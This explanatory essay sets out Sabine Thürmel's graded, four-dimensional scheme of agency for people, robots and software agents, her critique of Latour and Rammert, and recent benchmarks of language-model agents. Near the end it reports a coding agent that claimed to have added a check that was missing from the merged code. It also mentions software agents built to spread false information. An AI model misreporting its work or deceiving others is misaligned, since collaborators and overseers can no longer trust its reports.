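# Sabine Thürmel on action shared by people, robots and software agents, and on who is responsible for it

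## What problem does Sabine Thürmel address, and whose ideas does she start from?

Sabine Thürmel is a philosopher of technology who worked at the Technical University of Munich's Munich Center for Technology in Society. She writes about agency, the capacity to act, and especially the forms of it that people share with robots and software. In ordinary language, whatever takes part in a piece of work is either the one doing it or a tool. Thürmel thinks that many programs fit neither category well. Between 2012 and 2015 she developed a scheme that describes people, robots and programs in the same terms and grades them along several dimensions, whether they act alone or together.

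Thürmel's scheme first appeared in 2012 in a five-page paper, "A multi-dimensional agency concept for social computing systems". The paper was part of a symposium at a congress in Birmingham that July, which a British society for artificial intelligence and an international association for computing and philosophy held in honour of Alan Turing. According to AISB/IACAP's call for papers (*cfp*, 2012), the symposium merged two earlier series, one on social computing and social cognition, the other on social networks and multi-agent systems. The long version of the scheme is her 243-page German dissertation, *Die partizipative Wende* ("the participatory turn", 2013). *Participation in Smart Systems*, a short workshop paper, cites web pages that she consulted in November 2013. In 2015 she set out the scheme in English in *The Participatory Turn*, a chapter in a volume on collective agency edited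 by Catrin Misselhorn. A companion chapter on agent-based systems covers much of the same ground for readers interested in computer simulation. Both chapters discuss at length who or what can act, but only briefly who is responsible for the result.

### Software agents and the systems they form

A software agent is a program that persists over time, pursues set goals without step-by-step instruction, and interacts with users or other programs. Thürmel traces the idea to the computer scientist Carl Hewitt, whose "actor model" of 1973 described self-contained objects that have an internal model, exchange messages and run in parallel. Many definitions have followed, and she finds persistence, autonomy, interactivity and flexibility in all of them. The autonomy is limited, because people set the goals and the agent decides only when and how to pursue them. One of her standard examples is a bidding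 agent in high-frequency trading, which places bids without human intervention and may adjust its strategy to the trading patterns it detects.

A multi-agent system consists of several such agents interacting without a central controller. Some researchers use these systems for simulation, for instance to see how a crowd leaves a building before they draw up an evacuation plan. Others have the agents solve problems together, which suits cases such as disaster response, where knowledge is scattered and the relations between the parties change as the work goes on. In the ALADDIN project, which Thürmel cites repeatedly, researchers built a demonstrator that coordinates emergency services through electronic market mechanisms. These work roughly like an auction in which agents make offers for tasks and the offers determine who does what, so no single dispatcher needs to know the whole situation.

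A cyber-physical system connects such programs to the material world. Sensors measure the surroundings, programs process the readings, actuators such as motors and switches act on the surroundings, and a network links the parts. If the parts have to coordinate, engineers can embed software agents in them. Thürmel's examples are smart energy grids, in which supply and demand adjust to each other from the bottom up, and distributed health monitoring, in which people, robots and programs would together look after patients wherever those patients are. Engineers first simulate such systems and then let them control real processes. People may still step in case by case to settle conflicts that nobody has managed to formalise.

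The same program can therefore run in a laboratory with only software agents, or in a real emergency with real crews. Thürmel says it has "virtual actuality" in the first setting and "real actuality" in the second. She adapts this from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, who holds that technology opens up possibilities that become real only through use. A program's specification fixes what the system could do, and each run realises some part of that. Thürmel calls this potential "agency" and its exercise "action".

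### The participatory turn

The dissertation takes its title from its thesis that computer-based artefacts are no longer mere tools and have become partners in interaction. Thürmel speaks of a "participatory turn" in the division of labour between humans and nonhumans. She defines participation as being involved, through communication, in a computer-mediated and often open organisation that pursues a predefined goal. This definition excludes a hammer but does not require a mind, so an agent that makes offers in a rescue auction meets it.

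She bases the thesis on the degrees of freedom that engineers now build into programs. An agent can have such freedom when it acts by itself, on somebody's mandate, or in collaboration. Groups of agents can also organise themselves and form coalitions, and people develop new habits in response. However, Thürmel quotes the sociologist Johannes Weyer, who observed that delegating control to autonomous machines narrows people's options and pushes them to adapt. It is hard to adapt to a system that is also adapting.

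By Thürmel's own account, the turn had gone less far than the word suggests when she announced it. She notes in the workshop paper that multi-agent systems were used mainly in computational science projects, and that in most applications the agents' commitment to a goal was "hard-wired". The rescue system was a demonstrator. She also calls the partnership asymmetric, because people and technical agents have different cognitive systems and share only part of their experience. Her thesis seems best read as a claim about the direction of development and about a gap in the available concepts. With only "tool" and "person" to choose from, there is no good way to describe the bidding agent, let alone a team that includes it.

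Thürmel wants to characterise agency among humans, robots and software agents so that every current form of interplay can be analysed. She also wants the characterisation to leave room for future technology and be no more complicated than necessary. Sociologists had worked on this problem for some time, and she starts from two of their accounts.

### Latour's flat concept of agency

Actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour developed with Michel Callon and others, grew out of close observation of laboratories and engineering projects. Its practitioners describe people and things in the same terms. They call anything that makes a difference to a course of events an "actant", whether it is a scientist, an instrument or a text. Actants form associations with one another, a process that Latour and Callon call translation, and an innovation succeeds if these associations become stable. Researchers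 start with a network that people now take for granted and trace how it formed. The theory does not rank actants by agency, so it places a scientist no higher than an instrument.

Thürmel rejects the flatness. She also says that Latour has a conventional notion of technology as a tool, and that his studies include no smart machines or agent systems. Her other objection is that he looks only at systems already in operation, and so has no use for the difference between what a system could do and what it is doing. She thinks anyone with an ethical interest in technology needs that difference, as well as the one between virtual and real actuality, since a plane crash in a simulator is very different from a real one.

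The first objection fits Latour's best-known examples, such as the mechanical door-closer he wrote about in a 1988 article, but it goes too far as a claim about all his work. His book *Aramis* is about a planned automated transit system in Paris, with small driverless cars that would travel in formation without being physically coupled. The technology was fairly smart, and the project's backers gave it up before it entered service. Still, Latour cannot distinguish such a car from a door-closer in his flat vocabulary, and Thürmel needs that distinction.

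### Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's levels

Like Latour, the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer want to study people and things together, but they insist that agency comes in degrees. In 2002 they proposed a model with three levels, adapted from Anthony Giddens's theory of human action. Rammert (2008) describes the levels in *Where the action is* as follows.

| Level | What it takes | Lowest degree | Highest degree |
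|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Behaviour that has effects | A brief irritation | A permanent restructuring of action |
| Contingency | Being able to do otherwise | Selecting from options given in advance | Generating one's own actions |
| Intentionality | Conduct open to description in terms of aims and beliefs | Ascription of simple dispositions | Guidance by complex semantics |

The model classifies performances regardless of who or what carries them out. A cash machine and a bank clerk who hand over the same notes do the same thing at the level of causality. People act on the lower levels for much of the day. Rammert cites an estimate that only about five percent of human activities follow from intentions people have reflected on. Programs can reach the second level when they choose between courses of action or revise their own routines.

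Rammert then asks who is flying when an Airbus takes two hundred tourists to Tenerife. The pilot, co-pilot and flight controllers all contribute, and the airline planned the route. For most of the journey the autopilot measures and corrects height, speed and direction, and the automatic landing system sometimes limits how far the pilot can intervene. Rammert concludes that the acting unit is the whole "hybrid constellation" of people, machines and programs. He calls this distributed agency, and Thürmel adopts the idea.

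She has three objections to the rest of Rammert's account. He studies agency only "in medias res", in the midst of things, and so records only snapshots. He leaves out how an individual's capacities develop, even through learning by trial and error, which many machines and animals can do. And he treats the agency of technology as a "practical fiction", a phrase she quotes from a 2011 paper, which keeps the old distinction between human and technical agency.

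The complaint about snapshots fits poorly with what Rammert wrote in 2008. He borrows "in medias res" from the social theorist Steve Fuller, who contrasts it with agency "ex nihilo", in which an actor starts everything from nothing, like a creator god. Studying agency in medias res means reconstructing an action from the many activities before and around it. Rammert even argues that we can't tell from a single moment what somebody is doing. A twitch of the eye turns out to be flirting or a nervous tic only after the other person responds and the first person responds in turn.

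Rammert also considers design, though Thürmel's remark that technical agents are not black boxes and that engineers can analyse them in detail might suggest otherwise. His second scale, for technical objects alone, runs from passive through semi-active, reactive and proactive to cooperative, and he illustrates it with a brake. A purely mechanical brake is a simple tool. Adding a small motor makes it semi-active, and adding a feedback instrument makes it reactive. The brakes of a high-speed train are proactive because they monitor the train's state and start by themselves. If the brakes on different wheels also communicate, the system is cooperative. Placing a brake on this scale requires knowing how engineers built it. Rammert adds that talk of agency yields no new insight at the lowest two or three levels.

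Thürmel is wrong to say that Rammert's perspective takes no account of learning. On the first page of his 2008 paper, he describes software agents that change their action programs through case-based learning, and he returns to the point several times. A better criticism is that learning has no scale of its own in his model, where it is one of several things that can raise a program to the level of contingency. If two trading agents choose among the same options but only one improves with experience, the model might well put both on the same level. That is the wrong result for many purposes, including judging what the agents will do next month. Thürmel's own scheme has a separate dimension for adaptivity, alongside activity level, interaction and the personification of others.

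The remaining option is the practical fiction. In the passages Thürmel quotes, Rammert says that this fiction has real consequences and is more than an illusion or a manner of speaking, which she finds somewhat vague. He held a similar position in 2008, when he wrote that a chess program cannot literally intend to win, but programmers can construct it as if it did. He thought sociologists should observe where people actually use the vocabulary of intention to control or interpret a machine. Thürmel would rather base the description on the conceptual model that the designers wrote down. To do this, she uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of a "level of abstraction", the set of variables someone chooses for observing and describing a system. A designer, a sociologist and a lawyer may describe the same rescue system at different levels without any of them making anything up.

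This is an improvement where the designers' model is available and explains the behaviour. But Thürmel still distinguishes humans from machines more than her criticism would suggest, because she too reserves self-conscious, intentional behaviour for humans "for the foreseeable future". Rammert allows that intentionality may belong to conscious human actors by definition, whereas Thürmel treats the difference as a fact about present machines that engineers might narrow.

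Sociologists still use the idea of distributed agency. Rammert's publisher presents his *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology* as a programme for sociology after actor-network theory, with case studies that include self-driving cars and video surveillance. Schrape's *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* (2025) applies the idea to contemporary AI. Kropp and Renner's *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026) uses "co-agency" for responsible action that people and machines produce jointly. Thürmel draws more specifically on Rammert's scale for technical objects. Her first dimension, activity level, starts from that scale and keeps its lower levels almost unchanged.

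## How does she grade the capacity to act?

In the subtitle of her dissertation, Thürmel announces a "multidimensional, gradual concept" of the capacity to act. Its dimensions are activity level, adaptivity, interaction and the personification of others, and each has several levels. To place a program on these scales, one must first know whether the placement concerns what the program could do or what it is doing now, and in what sense it is an agent at all. Thürmel answers these questions with ideas from Christoph Hubig and Luciano Floridi.

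### What a system could do and what it does

Thürmel follows Hubig in locating a program's potential in its specification, which each run realises. Hubig adds that a technical system remains only a possibility until somebody sees it as relevant to what they want to do and builds it into a concrete context of action. Thürmel therefore grades capacities separately from their exercise. She takes a program observed running in a test to show virtual actuality, and one observed running in the world to show real actuality.

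An engineer can't always determine a system's potential from its specification, though. In a multi-agent system, the agents' interactions can produce patterns that nobody programmed into any single agent. In her companion chapter on agent-based systems, Thürmel adopts a definition on which a phenomenon is truly emergent if simulation is the best way to predict it. Designers of such a system have to run it, probably many times, to learn what it can do. Thürmel seems aware of this difficulty, since she promises only "educated guesses" about future behaviour and warns against applying laboratory results to the real world without great care. The upper limits in her scheme are most reliable for simple machines and are only estimates for agents that learn.

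### Describing a machine as an agent

In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, Floridi defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a typed variable plus a statement of which feature of a system it represents. A typed variable is a name together with the set of values it can take.

One of his examples is a traffic light. In Rome, a variable for its colour needs the values red, amber and green. In Oxford it needs a fourth, because red and amber light up together for part of the cycle. Someone building the light would do better with a measure of wavelength. These descriptions suit different purposes, and each can be wrong about a particular light.

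Thürmel's dimensions can serve as observables of this kind. "Activity level" is a variable, its values are the levels she lists, and it represents the feature she defines. Calling a trading program an agent then means reporting its values on such variables. The report doesn't imply that the program has a mind, but it could be wrong. For instance, the program isn't "active" in her sense if it can't choose between alternatives.

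This is how she avoids treating technical agency as a fiction. In her 2012 paper in *Social Computing Social Cognition Social Networks AISB2012*, she says a pragmatic fiction is essentially a manner of speaking, whereas a level of abstraction corresponds to a functional abstraction. That is unfair to Rammert, who rejects this reading, but her own position doesn't depend on the contrast.

Floridi and Jeff Sanders used levels of abstraction more boldly, to class some artificial systems as moral agents because they are interactive, autonomous and adaptable. The chapter *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises both their notion of morality and their use of these three properties. Thürmel's dimensions overlap with the three, but she uses hers to describe agency and does not infer moral standing from them, so the criticism largely does not apply to her.

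### The four dimensions

Activity level measures how far an entity's behaviour starts from within. Thürmel gives the fullest version of the scale in *The Participatory Turn*, her chapter in *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015).

| Activity level | What the entity does | Thürmel's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Nothing by itself | Road bumpers, hammers, nails |
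| Semi-active | Carries out a fixed behaviour once started | Hydraulic pumps, compilers, basic help assistants |
| Reactive | Gives identical output for identical input | Heating systems, swarm intelligence systems |
| Active | Perceives, plans and acts, choosing between alternatives | Some robots, bidding agents in high-frequency trading |
| Proactive | Also predicts what others will do and revises its plan | Traffic control systems, some emergency-response systems |
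| Goal-setting | Sets its own goals and pursues them, monitoring and controlling itself | People |

An entity has to be at least reactive to count as an agent. A heating control therefore qualifies, but a compiler, the program that translates code into a form a machine can run, does not. The compiler is much more complicated, so the scale doesn't measure sophistication. The boundary is a little blurred, since a compiler, like a heating control, gives identical output for identical input. Presumably the difference is that a heating control keeps responding to its surroundings while it runs. Thürmel also lists ant colony algorithms as reactive. These search for good routes by having simulated ants mark promising paths, but the choice of path is usually partly random, so they don't strictly fit her definition.

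Adaptivity is the ability to change one's observable characteristics in response to changes in the environment. Thürmel uses the biological term "plasticity of the phenotype" for it, and she counts traits as observable even if only a technical procedure can make them visible. The scale begins with totally rigid entities and continues through simple conditioning to learning from past experience and planning accordingly. Thürmel puts automatic bidding agents and cars on autopilot among the machines that learn from experience. At the human end, people reflect on what has happened to them and revise their long-term strategies and the goals behind them.

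Both dimensions depend on something inside the entity that links input to output. In people, a cognitive system connects perception with action. In a robot or program, an artificial counterpart connects sensor readings or other input with output. Thürmel puts the word "cognitive" in quotation marks when she applies it to this counterpart.

Thürmel uses "interaction" to mean coordination through communication. The lowest value on her scale is no communication. One-way or delayed forms, such as notices on a bulletin board, come next, followed by hard-wired cooperation mechanisms. Structured communication, which follows a script written in advance, ranks above these; an electronic auction is an example. The highest value is ad hoc communication, in which the parties can exchange any content as needed. Thürmel reported in 2015 that most technical agents still followed scripts and that ad hoc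 communication was often still a technical challenge. In shorter versions of the scheme, she names only three points on this scale: uncommunicative, hard-wired and ad hoc.

The least intuitive dimension, the personification of others, concerns what an entity attributes to those it deals with. Someone who treats a printer as a person therefore raises their own score, not the printer's. Thürmel compares this dimension to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. She also cites the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who sees personification as a way to deal with uncertainty about who or what one is facing.

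Most artefacts and programs do not personify anything, and swarm systems coordinate well without doing so. At the lowest positive level, an agent assumes that another is disposed to behave in a certain way, an assumption common in game theory. Some robots have "minimal models of the mind" of this general kind. Great apes come next, and according to the research Thürmel cites, chimpanzees understand others in terms of what they perceive and pursue but lack a full human-like grasp of belief and desire. Human infants understand others as intentional agents. At the highest level, an agent understands others as mental actors with thoughts of their own.

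The upper part of this scale comes from studies of apes and children. Thürmel doesn't expect machines to develop as humans did, though she thinks engineers can learn from these studies. The order of the levels is therefore uncertain for machines. A program might model what a customer believes without first having anything like a chimpanzee's understanding of what others can see.

### Types, individuals and the threshold for acting

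Thürmel distinguishes a type of entity, such as "bidding agent", from its individual instances. For a type, the analyst records the highest value it can reach on each dimension. The result is a tuple, an ordered list of values:

*type* = (activity, adaptivity, interaction, personification), each at its maximum

This tuple fixes a point in a four-dimensional space. An individual has a tuple of its own, with a time stamp:

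*individual at time t* = (activity, adaptivity, interaction, personification), each as it is at *t*

An individual's point moves as its state changes. A sleeping person is close to passive, although people as a type have the highest activity level. Thürmel also lists the potentials for individual and joint action, but she derives both from the four dimensions, so they don't need separate axes. There is also no axis for whether a run is virtual or real. A rescue agent could occupy the same point in a simulation and in an earthquake, so the analyst has to note the setting separately.

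Recording the maximum on each dimension separately can mislead. Suppose a rescue robot can either predict the movements of a crowd or handle unscripted requests, but lacks the computing power to do both at once. Its type still receives the high value on both dimensions, a combination that no individual robot ever reaches. Floridi's method deals with this by adding a condition that specifies which combinations of values can occur. For instance, four traffic lights at a crossing can't all be green if they are working properly. Thürmel doesn't add such conditions, but an analyst using her scheme could.

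Reactivity is enough to make something an agent, but not to make it capable of acting. Thürmel distinguishes acting from merely behaving by using a condition from the sociologist Peter Kappelhoff. An individual can act if it develops as a complex adaptive system that processes information by rules and, on that basis, solves problems through adaptive behaviour. She concludes that the ability to learn and adapt is crucial.

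A heating control is therefore an agent that never acts, which fits awkwardly with her use of "action" for the exercise of agency. A trading program that plans many steps ahead but never changes its strategy would also merely behave, while a cruder one that learns from its losses might act. This will seem odd to anyone who associates action with planning, but it suits her view that Rammert neglected learning. In the 2012 paper she introduces the threshold as "one option", so she may not be firmly committed to it.

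It is also unclear whether the condition requires an individual to be adaptive now or only to have adapted in the past. The condition concerns how an individual came to be what it is, so a program that learned its strategy from old market data and now runs unchanged might pass. If the program must still be adaptive, it fails. Thürmel doesn't settle this in either of her 2015 chapters.

### A worked classification

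Thürmel mostly gives examples for one scale at a time. The table below places four entities on every scale. Half of the sixteen placements are hers, and the others, marked "inferred", apply her definitions to cases she doesn't discuss.

| | Activity | Adaptivity | Interaction | Personification of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Passive | Rigid (inferred) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) |
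| Heating control | Reactive | Rigid (inferred) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| Automatic bidding agent | Active or proactive | Learns from experience | Structured, by script | None, or simple dispositions (inferred) |
| Person | Goal-setting | Revises strategies and goals through reflection | Ad hoc (inferred) | Others as mental actors |

The heating control differs from the hammer on only one dimension, but that is enough to make it an agent. Of the three artefacts, only the bidding agent is above the threshold for acting. Its personification value is uncertain because it may adapt to market patterns without attributing them to anyone. A program can track prices without a model of other traders, but it needs at least a simple one to predict that a particular rival will bid late.

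### How well do the scales hold up?

The bidding agent has two entries because Thürmel herself classifies it in two ways. In *The Participatory Turn* she lists bidding agents in high-frequency trading as active. In the companion chapter, also from 2015, she says such an agent bids "proactively" and can perform proactive actions.

Part of the explanation is that she defines "proactive" differently in the two chapters. Proactive entities anticipate the behaviour of others in *The Participatory Turn*, while in the companion chapter they make a "self-reflective individual selection". A program that predicts its rivals but never examines its own choices would be proactive by the first definition and only active by the second. The companion chapter also has no semi-active level. By Floridi's rules, the two meanings of "proactive" are different observables with the same name. His example is wine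 tasters who use different lists of colours and so are not observing the same variable, even if both call it "colour".

So the two classifications don't strictly contradict each other. But the definitions don't explain the higher grade very well, because self-reflection seems a demanding requirement for a trading program. Thürmel's reason is that the agent bids without human intervention, which is also true of many merely active machines. She probably uses "proactive" there in its everyday sense of taking the initiative.

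A further problem is that the definition in terms of anticipation makes two of the dimensions overlap. To anticipate what another agent will do, an entity normally has to assume that the other is disposed to behave in some way, which is already the lowest positive level of personification. A proactive entity with no personification should therefore be rare or impossible. An analyst who treats the two values as separate evidence of agency will count some of the same ability twice.

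The analyst also can't add the values up. The scales are ordinal, so they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. Nobody knows whether the step from reactive to active is as large as the step from scripted to ad hoc communication, and Thürmel gives no rule for weighing one against the other. The four entities in the table happen to form a clear sequence, since no value falls as one reads down a column, but other entities may not. For example, a robot that plans its own route but communicates with nobody is higher on activity and lower on interaction than a reactive program that follows an auction script. We can't tell from the scheme which of them has more agency.

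Later work suggests that this needn't be a defect. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) also describes each system by a profile of its goal-directedness, autonomy, ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. The choice of dimensions matters more. Thürmel handles direct effects on the world outside her four scales, by distinguishing virtual from real actuality. Her scales include communication and the treatment of others, which makes them better suited to teams.

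Her four dimensions also leave out emotions, drives and needs, which she considers important. In the companion chapter she argues that results from social simulations may not transfer to real life, partly because people have all three, while software agents have at best synthesised emotions. A simulated crowd could match a real one on all four dimensions and still not panic. Thürmel wants as few dimensions as possible, but evacuation planning may need more than four.

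Her best reply to most of these objections is that the scheme is a tool for describing systems, which users should fit to their purpose. She says the levels on each axis are only examples, which an analyst can adjust to the systems being compared. On this view, bidding agents have no single correct position in the scheme. A researcher studying how traders respond to one another needs a level for anticipation, but someone checking which machines can operate unattended may not.

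Floridi himself limits this reply. He denies that "anything goes" once the level of abstraction is explicit, since we can still compare levels by their coherence, their use of the available data and how well they explain and predict. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction*, asks how such levels should be specified and suggests adding annotations that state the intended perspective. Thürmel's scales could benefit from such annotations. An analyst would define "proactive" before classifying anything and keep to that definition throughout the comparison.

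Once the meanings are fixed, the scheme can be used to compare versions of one system that differ in who fills a role, which is one of the uses Thürmel intends. Suppose a rescue service replaces a human dispatcher with a software agent. Both may be proactive and learn from earlier emergencies, but the agent communicates by script and attributes only simple dispositions to the crews. The service can use the comparison to identify possible problems, such as a frightened crew member reporting something the script doesn't cover.

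## When do people and machines act together, and can a machine commit itself?

When a rescue service replaces its dispatcher with a software agent, the crews get a new tool and perhaps a new partner. In 2015 Thürmel arranged the relations between people and technical agents in a sequence from fixed use to flexible partnership.

| Relation | What it involves | Thürmel's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instrumental | The technology is a lasting part of the person | Cyborgs |
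| Temporary instrumental | The person uses the technology for a while | Exoskeletons, virtual servants, robotic pets |
| Principal and agent | The person delegates a task | Programs that handle mail, sales or news; robots that follow directives |
| Flexible partnership | People and technical agents solve a problem together | Hybrid multi-agent systems |

A machine's activity level doesn't determine its place in this sequence. Thürmel thinks a robotic pet may be active, which ranks it above a heating control, but she lists it here as a temporary instrument. She doesn't say exactly where delegation ends and partnership begins, though a remark elsewhere suggests a test. She writes that when members of a group share their plans and redistribute the labour during the work, they must attribute capabilities to each other and treat each other as "some kind of person". By that test, a bidding agent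 that follows its owner's directives is a delegate, while a rescue agent that takes over a search because a crew is stuck is closer to a partner.

*Interacting with Machines* treats it as an open question whether the concepts of partnership, joint action and trust fit dealings between people and machines. A machine's human-like body or sensible response can easily make someone feel they have a partner. Thürmel needs conditions for acting together that don't depend on this feeling, and she looks for them in the philosophy of action and in research on apes and children.

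### What acting together requires

People on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to one another's movements, but they aren't walking together. The philosopher Michael Bratman asks what more acting together requires. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists his three requirements: mutual responsiveness (roughly, participants respond to what the others intend and do), commitment to the joint activity, and commitment to mutual support (roughly, they are prepared to help each other do it). Their plans also have to mesh. Two medics' plans don't mesh if both intend to evacuate a patient but one intends to use the lift and the other the stairs.

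Thürmel thinks household robots trained in basic cooperation may be the first tentative examples of such activity. She also says that teams of people, robots and programs in experimental factories and health care projects display "modest sociality", another of Bratman's terms. That goes too far, because Bratman uses the term for small groups whose members share intentions and have no asymmetric authority over one another, whereas people set the goals of Thürmel's technical agents. She lists shared agency in such teams as a subject for future work, so her remarks are best taken as a hypothesis.

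Thürmel draws on a comparison of chimpanzees and children by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues. Chimpanzees can reach group decisions on a specific matter while each pursues its own interest. They help others achieve things, but are less inclined to share resources and don't offer useful information. Young children seem to have a biological disposition to help and share. Working together also makes children share more equally, but it doesn't have this effect on chimpanzees.

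Thürmel uses this research to grade how agents can act together, following the upper levels of her personification scale. Great apes can engage in joint action in a limited sense, infants can take part in shared action, and anyone who understands others as mental actors can take part in collective action. The grades depend on how the participants understand each other, not on how well the group performs. A swarm of simple programs could therefore rank below two toddlers stacking blocks together, even if it found the best route through a city.

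### Two kinds of commitment

Thürmel is more interested in agents whose commitment can change while they work than in those with a hard-wired goal. To describe them, she borrows the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's distinction, from a 2013 conference talk, between individual commitments "powered by practical rationality" and joint commitments that rest on obligations and entitlements.

Suppose a software agent has offered to get a road cleared, and an ambulance crew plans its route expecting this. If the agent's commitment rests on practical rationality, it keeps to the task because switching would waste effort and disrupt plans that its own goal depends on. Once a better option outweighs that waste and disruption, it has no reason to continue. If the commitment is joint, the agent owes the crew a clear road even when a better option comes up.

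People can make both kinds of commitment. Thürmel grants current technical agents the rational kind but says they do "not necessarily" have the joint kind. Her caution seems right. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher she cites, holds that partners in a joint activity may hold each other accountable. The crew could reasonably complain if the road stayed blocked, but it is hard to see what the agent could claim if the crew took another route without telling it. Gilbert does not consider these obligations essentially moral, so a machine might not have to be a moral person to be a partner, but it would still need to be entitled to hold the crew accountable.

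The designer of a simulation can write social norms into it and set the penalties for breaking them. Thürmel leaves open whether such synthetic norms should count as obligations, or give anyone entitlements, outside virtual environments. In a real rescue, the crews would also have to accept the program's claims on them, and a designer cannot make them do so by writing a specification.

A machine without joint commitments can still be more than a tool. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, describe a "social autonomy" that agents can have when they collaborate through delegation and help. One part, meta-level autonomy, is the ability and opportunity to negotiate about the delegated task or change it. The other, realisation autonomy, is discretion over how to carry the task out. A dispatcher agent that chooses a crew's route has realisation autonomy,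 and if it can also propose sending another crew, it has some meta-level autonomy.

Thürmel thought in 2013 that certain software agents might already have social autonomy, and called the resulting behaviour "proto-social". She added that they needn't follow the belief-desire-intention model, a common design in which a program represents those three states explicitly. Social autonomy makes talk of commitment more natural, because an agent that can hand a task back can also keep it. But it doesn't create an obligation, just as a contractor who can renegotiate a job is bound by the agreement rather than by the ability to renegotiate.

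Thürmel suggests, only as a direction for future work, that the philosopher Stephen Darwall's work could help extend her scheme to attribute commitments to both people and technical agents. Darwall connects obligation with the demands that people have the authority to make of one another. His account could lead to a stricter test than she wants. It requires those under an obligation to be able to recognise the authority of the demand and hold themselves to it, so a program that merely calculates what it would lose through a penalty would fail.

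### Ethical agents and egoists

Thürmel adopts four classes from the philosopher James Moor for the ethical side of machine behaviour. The descriptions below follow Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, which briefly restates his view.

| Class | Description | Moor's example | Thürmel's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A watch that helps its owner to be on time | Software agents used as mere tools |
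| Implicit ethical agent | Its design includes ethical considerations, typically safety or security | A cash machine that checks for available funds | Electronic auction systems |
| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information and can resolve conflicts between principles | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots | Disaster management systems |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | None; she leaves the possibility open |

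Thürmel counts a disaster management system as an explicit ethical agent only if it represents ethics explicitly and operates effectively on that basis, but she concludes that the first "proto-ethical systems" are already in place. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, was more reserved and called an explicit ethical robot "futuristic at the moment". His disaster example is a robot that might one day distribute aid more competently and fairly than people did after Hurricane Katrina.

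The rescue demonstrator that Thürmel cites allocates tasks by auction. It belongs with the implicit agents unless its designers also gave it principles about, say, whom to rescue first. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, so Thürmel's conclusion holds for simple cases.

Thürmel's openness about full ethical agents needs qualifying today. She quotes Moor's definition, under which such an agent can make ethical judgements generally and justify them reasonably. Current language models can give judgements on almost any moral question and support them with reasons, often good ones. That part of the definition therefore excludes them less clearly than it excluded the programs of 2013. Excluding them now depends mostly on the criteria of consciousness, intentionality and free will, and fluent moral reasoning doesn't show that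 a system has these.

Thürmel also warns that multi-agent systems may be especially suited to modelling egoists, who see others only as "social tools". She cites Noreen Herzfeld's comparison of software agents with sociopaths. She worries that researchers might test a policy on simulated egoists and then apply it to people who care about each other. Better models of other minds wouldn't remove the problem, because a liar also benefits from knowing what others believe, and Thürmel notes that programmers can build "mischievous" agents that spread false information when it suits them. In Tomasello's work, chimpanzees differ from children in both understanding and willingness to share, but Thürmel's personification scale includes only the first of these.

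The warning applies to agents that maximise a payoff set by their programmers. Language models often err in the other direction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare them with people in strategic games. In one, GPT-3.5 tended more towards fairness than people did in the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to give to another. Others found that language models cooperated more than people on average in public goods games, or varied less than people in a simulated market. Most of the models are old, but a researcher who uses such agents in a simulation should worry that they are too generous and too similar to one another.

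A model's generosity in a game isn't evidence that it cares, either. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes pairs of prompts that differ by a single word about the model's persona, with one prompt eliciting generous choices in the dictator game and the other selfish ones.

### What today's agents can do

Researchers have since tested language models on two abilities that Thürmel found mostly missing in 2015, personifying others and communicating without a script.

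In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked six models to track what others believe and plan accordingly. In their scheduling task, five agents must fit five meetings into sixteen time slots. Two of them learn that an appointment can't move after all, and the news reaches either the whole group or only one intermediary. The model reads the full story, then states what each agent believes about the calendars. In a separate request, it must propose the best schedule from that agent's point of view, even if it wouldn't work in reality.

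On 91 of these stories, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the beliefs of all 455 agents correctly but found the best schedule for only 309 of them. Even a correct schedule is weak evidence that a model took the agent's perspective, because a schedule based on the true facts was just as good in about 96 percent of cases. It was worse in only 19 of the cases compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved all 19, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 10 each.

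Yin and colleagues also had the models coordinate helpers in a simulated house. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 38 of 40 tasks, although in separate questions it got only 71 percent of the helpers' individual beliefs right. A team can evidently succeed without an accurate picture of what each member believes. Still, when asked what another agent believes, the best models now come close to the top of Thürmel's personification scale, but they are less reliable at using the answer, which is what she wanted personification for.

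It is now easy to let agents communicate without a script, but this doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks for pairs of agents. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of a program, and the two features usually affected the same code. The agents could send each other any message at any time. The researchers then merged the results and tested both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features. Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly change the success rate.

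Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 42 percent to false expectations about the partner, 32 percent to broken commitments and 26 percent to poor communication. One agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warns that an addition will cause a conflict, and the other replies that it will add the complete section.

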